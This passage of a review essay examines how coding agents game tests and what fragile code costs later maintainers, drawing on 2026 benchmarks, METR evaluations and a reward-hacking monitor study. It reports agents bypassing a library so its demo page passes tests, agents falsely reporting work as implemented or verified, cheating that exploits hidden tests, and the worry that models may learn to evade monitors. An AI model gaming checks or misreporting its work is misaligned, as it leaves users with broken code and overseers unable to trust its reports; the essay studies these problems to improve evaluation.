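A cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the tasks. Current agents can cheat 1% of the time or 50% of the time, depending on whether honest work can pass. Task difficulty may also matter. Gabor and colleagues found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but warn that the cheating may have shifted to harder tasks, which a fixed set of problems would not reveal.

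### A library that its own demo does not use

An experiment by three Microsoft researchers found agents doing only what the tests required on a larger task than a repair. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive web table with columns that the user can sort and resize. The original used a toolkit called React, and the agents had to reproduce it in another toolkit, Angular. The instructions specified a library, a package of reusable parts that other programs can call.

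The agents could study the working original, so they did not have to guess what the user wanted. The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser and compare its behaviour with the original's. A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the tests run on a demonstration page that is supposed to call the library.

Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent took part, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. In one condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In another, it could run them, and its instructions described them as a development aid and not the goal. The last condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never its code.

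The researchers also read the finished code to check whether the demonstration page used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table shows the range of scores and the number of runs in which the page bypassed the library for at least one of these functions.

| Condition | Claude: tests passed | Claude: runs with a bypass | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: runs with a bypass |
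|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165–189 | 0 of 3 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests and warning | 222 | 0 of 3 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests, no warning | 222 | 2 of 3 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

Without the tests, every agent wrote a real but incomplete library. When agents had the tests, their scores were nearly perfect except in one run, where GPT-5.5 never ran them and scored 161. But in seven of the eleven runs that used the tests, the agent put at least one function directly into the demonstration page. In some of these runs, the library had its own version of the function, which the page never called. In others, the library had no working version.

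Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they switched off the resizing code in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, the page still passed all 29 resizing tests. When they did the same to one of Claude's, 12 of the 29 failed. Both programs had originally scored 222, so nobody could have told from the score which library worked.

The next developer to install the library would quickly find the problem. If the library has no sorting code, her own page cannot sort. If it has sorting code that the demonstration page bypasses, she may get a version that has never been tested in a browser, and fixing it will not change the demonstration page.

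Ma and colleagues do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were correct and the agents exploited no leak. It does qualify under the broader definition used here, since the tests were meant to indicate a working library and the agents scored well without supplying one. Lack of skill does not explain Claude's behavior well, because Claude produced a properly connected library with a perfect score in four runs. Lack of skill is harder to rule out for GPT-5.5, which did not achieve both in any of its nine runs and may have found it too difficult to satisfy all the tests through a library.

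Access to the tests also seems to have displaced other good work. In all three runs without the tests, Claude packaged its library for publication and wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests. In its six runs with the tests, it did neither, even when the library was sound. This resembles a contractor neglecting details when paid for speed, although nobody had offered the agent a bonus. The experiment shows that the problem can occur in products people use, but 18 runs on a single task are too few to show how common it is.

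### Easy self-checks and false reports

The agents that had no access to the tests fell short in a different way, producing libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. They tested their work only with unit tests, which check separate pieces of code and could not show whether a person could operate the table. One agent considered trying the library in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

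In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes a similar pattern from training and testing such agents. An agent would guess which tests the grader was likely to run, write a few easy ones of that kind, and stop as soon as they passed. Fu borrows an example from Google DeepMind in which an agent checks only that its function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then writes a function that always returns an empty list. The agent's check passes without any tampering. Fu doesn't report how often this happened, so this is a practitioner's impression, but it is consistent with the Microsoft experiment.

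An agent may also describe unfinished work as finished. In one run that Ma and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented reusable parts for the table, including sorting, selection and resizing. But there was no library, and all its code was in a single 1,758-line file. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agent did not notice that its description didn't match its code.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a newer family of models, describes a case that is harder to excuse. While working inside the company, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When a user challenged it, the model found that the script had assigned the known answer to the result instead of computing it, much like the shop's lookup table.

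The same report suggests that such claims are becoming less common in everyday chat. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used another model to label the replies. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because OpenAI tested many kinds of misbehaviour at once without adjusting for the chance that some would appear to change by luck. In simulations of coding work by OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, though still rarely. OpenAI also saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, and suspects that the model's greater persistence is part of the cause.

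### One model, three scores

How a grader treats cheating can affect a measurement more than anything else does. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some cases the model had obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

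METR's estimate of the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) if it counts every attempt that involved cheating as a failure, as it normally does. The estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400) if it discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

Counting cheating attempts as failures makes sense if the user needs honest work, but it may underrate a model that could have solved the task properly and took a shortcut because one was available. Discarding those attempts avoids assuming that the model couldn't have solved the task, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. A grader who checked only whether attempts passed would have counted these as successes and arrived at the highest estimate.

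The choice also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is well outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR concludes that the model is not far ahead of its rivals, but it bases this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

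METR adds that a sharp drop in visible cheating would not necessarily be good news. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI shared incidents that its monitoring had caught. A later model with a cleaner record might have stopped cheating or learned to avoid detection, and METR says a test before release could not establish which.

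## What fragile code costs the next change

Somebody has to make the next change before anyone can measure how much extra work fragile code causes. The programmer who inherits the shop's date function may lose time because the code is broken, as with the lookup table, or because it works but is hard to change, as with the one-year rule.

Better tests on Friday could expose the first problem but not necessarily the second. Three benchmarks from 2026 require agents to build on their own earlier code, but only one can distinguish between the two problems.

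### Scoring a series of changes

The 100 tasks in *SWE-CI* come from the histories of 68 Python projects. Each task uses two versions of a project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart (a commit is a saved set of changes). The agents start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make it pass all the tests that the newer one passes. In each round, an "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. The next round starts from the code the programmer left.

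The grader first puts the code from each round on a common scale. Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting code and c* the target version. Then

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if c passes at least as many tests as c₀, and

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) if it passes fewer.

A value of 1 means that the agents have reached the target, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that no test passes any more. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the N rounds:

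EvoScore = (γ a(c₁) + γ² a(c₂) + … + γᴺ a(c_N)) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

When γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose the starting code passes 100 tests and the target passes 150. One agent's code passes 140, 130 and 120 tests after three rounds, so it closes 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4 of the gap. Another agent's code passes 120, 130 and then 140. With γ = 1, both agents score 0.6. With γ = 2, the rounds have weights of 2, 4 and 8, so the agent that declined scores 7.2 / 14 = 0.51 and the one that improved scores 9.6 / 14 = 0.69.

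The weighting is meant to reward agents whose early decisions make later work easier. Chen and colleagues found that giving later rounds more weight changed the rankings. Models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI did relatively better, while Kimi and GLM models did relatively worse.

But poor results in late rounds may not be caused by poor early code. The agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds, and Chen and colleagues explain that easy requirements get done first and hard ones pile up. A capable agent would face the same hard requirements at the end even if its earlier code were excellent. Isolating the effect of the earlier code would require testing the late requirements on code written by human developers as well, which the benchmark doesn't do. Raising γ further doesn't help, because with a very large γ the score depends almost entirely on the last round and so still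 grades the work at a single moment, just a later one.

The results on regressions are easier to interpret. Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided this in more than half. These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the instructions forbade both agents to run tests, which could have caught some regressions before handover.

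### Does untidy code make the next change fail?

From the first round, the architect in that benchmark can read tests for the project's final version. Real maintainers seldom know that much about future requirements, and *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) hides them from the agent. Its 36 problems contain 196 checkpoints, each with its own specification. The agent starts in an empty folder and writes a program to meet the first specification. It then has to extend its own code to meet the next one, with no memory of the earlier session. It never sees the tests, and it can organise the program however it likes.

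In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. The next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built assumptions about Python into the whole program has to rewrite much of it both times.

None of the 15 models completed a single problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the new tests at 28.1%, so in nearly half of those cases its program failed at least one older test. Across the models, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start of a problem and its end.

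Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code itself changed, in two ways. "Erosion" describes how far a program's complexity has collected in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with every added condition or loop. Each function gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 16 and 100 lines, and two functions with a CC of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160 and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so erosion is 160 / 200 = 0.8.

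"Verbosity" is the share of a program's lines that match one of 137 wasteful patterns, duplicate other code in the program, or both. If 200 lines out of 1,000 match a pattern and 150 are duplicates, with 50 lines in both groups, verbosity is (200 + 150 - 50) / 1,000 = 0.3.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the function read the user's options with a standard tool in six lines, but by the end it used a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

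The researchers compared these programs with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the open-source projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion rose over time in only 53% of the open-source projects. However, no human team wrote the same 36 programs, so some of the difference may come from comparing new command-line tools with established projects. Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison, between agents and human developers working on the same projects. Where the agents succeeded, they changed fewer lines than the developers had, but their code scored lower on a standard maintainability index.

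The evidence that untidy code makes later work harder is surprisingly weak. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues correlate erosion at one checkpoint with results at the next. The correlation is close to zero for the pass rate (−0.018) and small for cost (0.167). The number of lines in the program predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502.

An experiment with prompts offers a more direct test, because it made the code tidier on purpose. One prompt listed bad habits for the agent to avoid, such as heavy nesting and needless checks. The paper's summary says that such guidance reduced initial erosion and verbosity by "up to a third", while its main text gives 62.3% as the largest reduction in initial erosion. The detailed results, averaged over all checkpoints, are these:

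| Model | Erosion: plain prompt → tidy prompt | Verbosity: plain → tidy | Checkpoints with all tests passed: plain → tidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

By these figures, the prompt cut verbosity by about a third and erosion by a third to more than a half. Yet no model passed all the tests more often, and each checkpoint cost 11% to 25% more. If erosion were the main reason for failure at later checkpoints, GPT-5.5 should have improved a lot, because its erosion fell by more than half.

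Tidiness may still help. GPT-5.5's fall amounts to 11 checkpoints out of 196, which could partly be luck, and the extra instructions may have made the model follow the specification less closely. Except with GPT-5.4, the code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. A benefit might appear over twenty checkpoints that does not appear over eight. The benchmark establishes that agents leave their programs untidier with each extension, but not that this is why the extensions fail.

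### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how inherited code affects an agent's work by giving the agent the same task with two different starting points. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third change in each sequence, one run starts from the code that the project's developers had written up to that point, and the other starts from the agent's own earlier changes. Both runs use the same agent, model, request and hidden tests.

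The researchers also replayed the developers' own changes in order. They kept a sequence only if all the earlier tests still passed at each step, apart from a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails on the agent's version, the cause is the agent's code rather than a conflict in the project's history.

The experiment tested five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model showed a loss. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because on the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

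The loss was much larger, at 14.0 percentage points, under a stricter rule that counts a task as a success only if all the earlier tests pass too. Agents succeeded under this rule 33.6% of the time when they started from the developers' code and 19.6% when they started from their own.

Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's own code passed the earlier tests before the new task began. In 68% of the pairs, it did not.

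| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | New task solved: difference | Everything passes: developers' code | Everything passes: own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not already done | 619 | −1.1 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

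The last row leaves out a few tasks that the agent's earlier work had already completed and some that the researchers could not check. The loss disappears on the tasks that remain. Agents did 2.7 points better when they started from their own code, but the interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so there may be no real difference.

Part of the contrast follows from the stricter rule, because an agent that inherits a failing test and isn't told about it will usually leave it failing. Only 1.9% of these runs ended with every test passing. Success on the new task alone is the fairer comparison, and it shows a difference in the same direction. When the results are weighted by the number of pairs, about nine-tenths of the 5.6-point loss comes from starting code that already failed earlier tests.

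In one project, a fault in an agent's earlier code carried over into its next task. The agent first had to add a function that reads a list of file changes from text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text as well. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it found its earlier line-splitting code, copied the method and failed again.

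Most of the harm that Pan and colleagues measured came from defects already present in the submitted work, which the researchers' tests exposed. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26% it lacked a name that the tests expected or used it differently. A maintainer with those tests could have sent the work back when it was submitted. In the experiment, the work went on to the next task instead.

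### What three small steps can miss

That inference holds for the experiment, but several features of the experiment made it hard for any other cost to appear.

The typical developer's change touched only 17 lines, and the median project has about 1,750. An agent making changes of that size has written perhaps 2% of the program by the third task and inherited the rest from human developers, so it has had little opportunity to tangle the code. In *SlopCodeBench* the agent writes the whole program, so the two results don't contradict each other.

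Pan and colleagues also tested only three successive changes. The average loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. They do not report how much of that growth comes from code that still passed its tests, so their results don't show whether working code also makes new tasks harder after ten changes.

Pan and colleagues say that their interval rules out a disadvantage larger than half a point for code that passes earlier tests, but this is true only of the stricter measure. For the new task alone, the interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6, which allows a loss of nearly four points. This group is also favourable because it contains the sequences in which the agent had done well so far. These are easier on average, as the higher success rates from the developers' code show.

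They tested whether six features of the agents' earlier changes, such as extra lines, complexity, and the number of other parts of the program affected, predicted trouble. None did, but agents failed when starting from their own code and succeeded when starting from the developers' in only 36 cases, too few to detect any but a strong pattern. Agents did seem to benefit if their earlier change had touched the functions that the next task needed. The odds that an agent would succeed only when starting from its own code were then about twice as high.

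Some completions were fragile, and one broke later when the surrounding code changed. In a project that interprets schedules, the agent had to make the code run under Python 3, which no longer recognises the name "xrange". The developers had defined the name once for the whole file, but the agent replaced it only in the places that the task exercised. Its code passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later changes to the project then added code that used the old name, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed in parts of the program unrelated to the request.

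The one-year rule could pass all three benchmarks undetected. The 233 days in *SWE-CI* are a span of project history that the agents cover in at most 20 rounds, not a period in which anyone uses the program.

The next maintainer in SWE-Maintain is the same agent in a new session. When it succeeded from both starting points, it used only about 3% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) when starting from its own code than from the other starting point. But an agent can read an ugly 200-line function in seconds and does not get discouraged, while a person might need an afternoon to work through it.

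### When people inherit the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. New participants then each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

The newcomers took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the solution they received was AI-assisted. The researchers found no statistically significant difference and concluded that any advantage from the AI-assisted code was small at most and highly uncertain. AI users in the first group had finished in 30.7% less time (comparing medians), with no visible harm to the next person's work.

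This is the best evidence against a general penalty for AI-assisted code, because the experiment randomly assigned the code each developer inherited. It is weaker evidence about agents, because it took place in late 2024, when assistants mainly completed lines and answered questions. The developer decided what to keep, and could throw out something like the lookup table before anyone else saw it. Each solution also changed hands only once.

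Evidence from real projects is less reassuring. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file, then compared how the adopters changed over time with how 1,380 matched projects without such a file changed. If warnings rose by 56% in adopting projects and by 20% in similar ones, for instance, the estimated effect of Cursor would be a 30% increase (1.56 / 1.20 = 1.30).

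In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. The increase in duplicated code was too small to distinguish from chance.

A further analysis tested whether projects slowed down after their code got worse. It found that more warnings and more complexity in one month led to fewer added lines in the next, as we would expect if fragile code makes later changes harder. This analysis is the only one of these studies to connect the state of the code with a slowdown in real projects.

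The link is uncertain. The settings file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much anyone used it afterwards. Developers who lost interest would also produce a burst of new code followed by a return to normal. Adding fewer lines does not always mean slower progress, since a good repair may delete more than it adds. He and colleagues also warn that their results may not persist as the tools and people's habits change. Most of the adoptions happened between August 2024 and March 2025, before many of the agents discussed here existed.

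The two studies can both be right. Borg and colleagues compared one feature with another, while the study by He and colleagues followed whole projects in which the amount of code had suddenly grown. Each piece of code may be as easy to change as before, even as the total grows faster than its owners can check it.

### How long merged code stays unchanged

Researchers can also measure how long agents' code lasts. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked each of 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects until someone changed it or 2025 ended. All the lines came from pull requests (changes proposed for review) that the projects' maintainers had accepted.

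Rahman and colleagues' main result is a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), meaning that among lines that were still untouched, people changed agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines. Agents' lines therefore lasted somewhat longer. The reasons for the changes were similar. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the changes to agents' code and 32.5% of the changes to human code.

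That ratio weights every pull request equally, so it describes the typical contribution. Weighting every line equally is also valid and describes the typical line, but a few enormous pull requests then dominate the result, and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

The same researchers tested how far such choices decide the answer by analysing their data in 88 ways (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*). For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot, the size of the effect varied, but with one narrow exception no analysis found that their code changed sooner than human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method. When the researchers treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner. But one edit can alter thousands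 of lines in a project at once. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random.

Other groups have reported different results. Xia and Miller, whose study Rahman and colleagues discuss and re-run, found that lines written by agents were changed about as often overall as lines written by humans, but were changed in bug fixes at a 49% higher rate. If that is right, agents' code contains more faults that emerge after the merge. However, the finding depends on how bug fixes are identified. Rahman and colleagues had people label a sample of changes, and found that language models matched those labels much better than simple keyword rules did.

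Code survival has limits as a measure of quality and as a signal for training agents. These studies counted only lines that a maintainer had already accepted, so they left out the worst work. The labels attributing code to agents are also imperfect. In an audit of 325 pull requests attributed to agents, the agent had written all the substantial changes in only about two-thirds.

People change good code when they need it to do something new, and leave bad code alone until it causes problems. Suppose the shop had used the full rule in one branch and the one-year rule in another, and a researcher followed both until 31 December 2026. In November the programmer adds public holidays to the full rule, so the researcher records that the code did not survive. The programmer also looks at the one-year rule, can't work out what it does and puts off changing it until the new year. It survives the whole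 period and fails a few days later.

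## Stronger checks at the deadline

Waiting until January would expose the one-year rule, but the shop could also check the work more thoroughly on Friday. A better check could in principle find every defect that already exists by then, but it can only predict later breaks. For example, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days to see how often developers reworked or reverted them, which nobody could have observed on the day of the merge.

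Finding defects already present at the deadline would still help a great deal, since they caused most of the harm in SWE-Maintain. Test suites often have obvious gaps. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent on tasks written by another model, and decided each reward by running hidden tests on the final files. They found that even in the best batch, an average of only 37.6% of the requirements in a task's description had at least one matching test.

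Tests that agents write may not fill these gaps. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. A test with no explicit checks runs the code but fails only if the code crashes, so wrong answers can pass.

A stronger check does not have to be perfect. Let d be the probability that it catches the fragile version and f the probability that it wrongly rejects the durable one. With the shop's original figures (a reward of 20 points and costs of 10 and 4), the average payoffs are

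durable: 20(1 − f) − 10

fragile: 20(1 − d) − 4

The agent does better with the durable version when 20(d − f) > 6, that is, when d − f > 0.3. A check that catches half of the fragile work and wrongly rejects a tenth of the durable work meets this condition, but one that catches 80% and wrongly rejects 60% does not. Making a check stricter therefore improves the incentive only if it raises d by more than it raises f.

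### What maintainers would turn away

One stronger check is to ask the people who maintain a project whether they would accept the work. METR did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench that people had screened for faulty tests. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, mostly ones that had passed the benchmark's tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. METR did not tell them which patches came from an AI.

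The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for noise in the maintainers' decisions. For example, if 60% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 24% of all its patches, the adjusted acceptance rate is 0.24 / 0.68 = 35%, and the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate falls from 36 percentage points to 25. The actual gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it (standard error 2.7). With the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

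The gap looks larger when METR expresses it as a 50% time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because most of the tasks are of similar length.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem and others broke something else, so they already had defects that the tests missed. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which is closer to a problem that appears later. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor but also produced more patches that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, complaints about quality replaced many outright test failures, and the main change with Claude Sonnet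 4.5 was fewer of those complaints. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'.

Maintainers' pickiness about style doesn't explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as passing if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. By that standard, the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

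METR does not present this as a limit on what agents can do. Human contributors normally revise their patches after feedback, but each agent had only one attempt, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

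A reviewer can also directly estimate how much work remains after the deadline. In METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study, staff judged that the agent patches that had passed the tests would need an average of 26 more minutes of work before anyone could merge them. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. This rough estimate covers only four patches, but a team could subtract such a figure from the reward at handover.

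### How far human review can go

Human review is also uneven. If all 47 human patches deserved to be merged, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them (f = 0.32). At that rate, in the shop's example, they would have to reject the fragile version more than 62% of the time for durable work to be the better choice. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could come from the project or from the reviewer.

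Maintainers can also approve claims that nobody has checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at coding agents' changes that were meant to make programs run faster. Of 30 changes that projects merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

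The biggest obstacle in training is the amount of work to review. Kim and colleagues used 256 attempts for each update to their model, with 200 updates in each of five rounds, for a total of about 256,000. At ten minutes per review, a person would need more than 42,000 hours to grade them all. People can review a sample, but an automatic check has to grade the rest.

### Testing how the code is built

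*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small C++ projects to test agents' code in two ways. Functional tests check what the code does, and structural tests check how it is organised. The researchers designed each project so that a tempting shortcut and a more maintainable solution could both give the right answers. The agent's work has to pass both sets of tests, and the agent sees neither.

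One task involves a function that adds two numbers. Over three steps, the agent has to make it work for ordinary whole numbers, then for two types of decimal number, and finally for very large whole numbers. The agent can get correct sums either by copying the function for each type, which leaves four nearly identical definitions, or by writing a template, a single definition that the C++ compiler adapts to whatever type the program needs.

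The structural test checks the source file for a general definition, such as a template, and fails code that has more than one type-specific definition. Of the 23 set-ups that Zhu and colleagues tested (some models working as agents and others answering directly), 17 wrote a separate copy for each type. Anyone who later needs a fifth type will have to add another definition to that code, whereas a template would already cover it.

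In another task, the agent must add support for search filters typed as text, such as "priority=3". The project already has code that validates filters, and a maintainable solution would reuse it. The structural test therefore looks for signs of a second validator, including calls to the standard function that turns text into a whole number. None of the set-ups solved this task.

Of the 483 results, 175 passed both kinds of test and 64 passed every functional test but failed the structural one. With functional tests alone, 239 results would have passed, and about 27% of those had the structural fault. One table in the paper lists only 32 such results, but the text describes 54 in four tasks alone, so 64 is more plausible. These rates would not apply to ordinary work, because Zhu and colleagues built the projects to make shortcuts tempting and ran each set-up only once per task.

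Structural tests can catch some fragile work before it fails. The shop could require the date function to use the current year, and the one-year rule would fail that test on Friday. But an agent that knew about the requirement could write a function that reads the year and then ignores it. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses. This makes errors less likely, but only for the kinds of solution they thought of.

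Every structural test also depends on a prediction about what will change. Four copies of an addition function do little harm if nobody ever needs a fifth type. The code has no flaw to detect at the first step of that task, because a single definition for whole numbers is reasonable. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether the rejected designs made later work slower or less successful, and *SlopCodeBench* found only weak evidence of such a link.

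### Watching what the agent does

*The Verification Horizon* describes two additions to a reward based only on tests of the final files.

The first is a quality judge, which evaluates the tasks and their tests instead of the agent's code. The judge is an agent that explores the project, runs commands and reads the tests. It assesses whether the instructions contain enough information and whether the tests check what the instructions require. It matched human labels well on whether the instructions were clear, but less well on whether the tests fit the instructions. After the Qwen Team removed tasks that the judge rated poor, training produced better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third.

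The other addition is a monitor that runs during training and records the agent's commands, network access, use of the project's history, and the files it opens or edits. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original repair or opening a page that contains it. The agent receives a penalty for any match. After each stretch of training, another agent reads a sample of new attempts and looks for tricks not yet on the list.

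The table shows the effect, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The totals are the sum of the two rows above them.

| Result | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no suspicious pattern ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a suspicious pattern ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The result is partly circular because the monitor used to identify hacked attempts also set the penalties during training. An attempt counted as hacked if it passed the tests and triggered the monitor. An agent that had only learned to avoid the listed patterns would also have had a very low hacked rate, and any passes it got through unlisted shortcuts would have counted as clean.

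Because the total pass rate does not depend on the monitor, it should have stayed near 69% if the agent had kept all its old shortcuts and only hidden them. It fell by 7.7 points, which suggests that some of the earlier passes had depended on shortcuts the agent no longer used. The 20-point rise in clean passes may overstate how much the agent improved at programming. The monitor flags an agent for looking up a repair even if it could have solved the problem without one, so the agent trained without the monitor may have been more capable than its clean score suggests.

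A fairer comparison would give both agents the same tasks, with no network access and no copy of the fix in the project's history. If the monitored agent still passed more tests, the gain would come from honest problem-solving.

Monitoring did show that, late in the training run without a monitor, the clean rate fell sharply while the test pass rate stayed high. A developer who looked only at test results would have had little reason to worry.

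The patterns the Qwen Team describes mainly concern looking up existing repairs. An agent that writes the one-year rule doesn't look up a repair. It reads the request, writes code and runs the tests, just as an agent that writes the full rule does. A monitor would need to examine the code or the agent's reasoning to tell the two agents apart.

Language models can do some of this work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four models as judges of reward hacking on 1,577 coding examples. The models caught between 67% and 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 11.1% of the other examples. If a judge could distinguish fragile from durable code as well as these models detected hacks, d − f would easily exceed the 0.3 that the shop requires.

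A judge's flags are less reliable when hacks are rare. If 20 of 1,000 attempts were hacks, the judge with the highest detection rate would catch about 17 of them but also flag about 46 honest attempts. Penalising every flagged attempt would then mostly punish honest work, so someone would have to check the flags first.

### Judges that agents can learn to please

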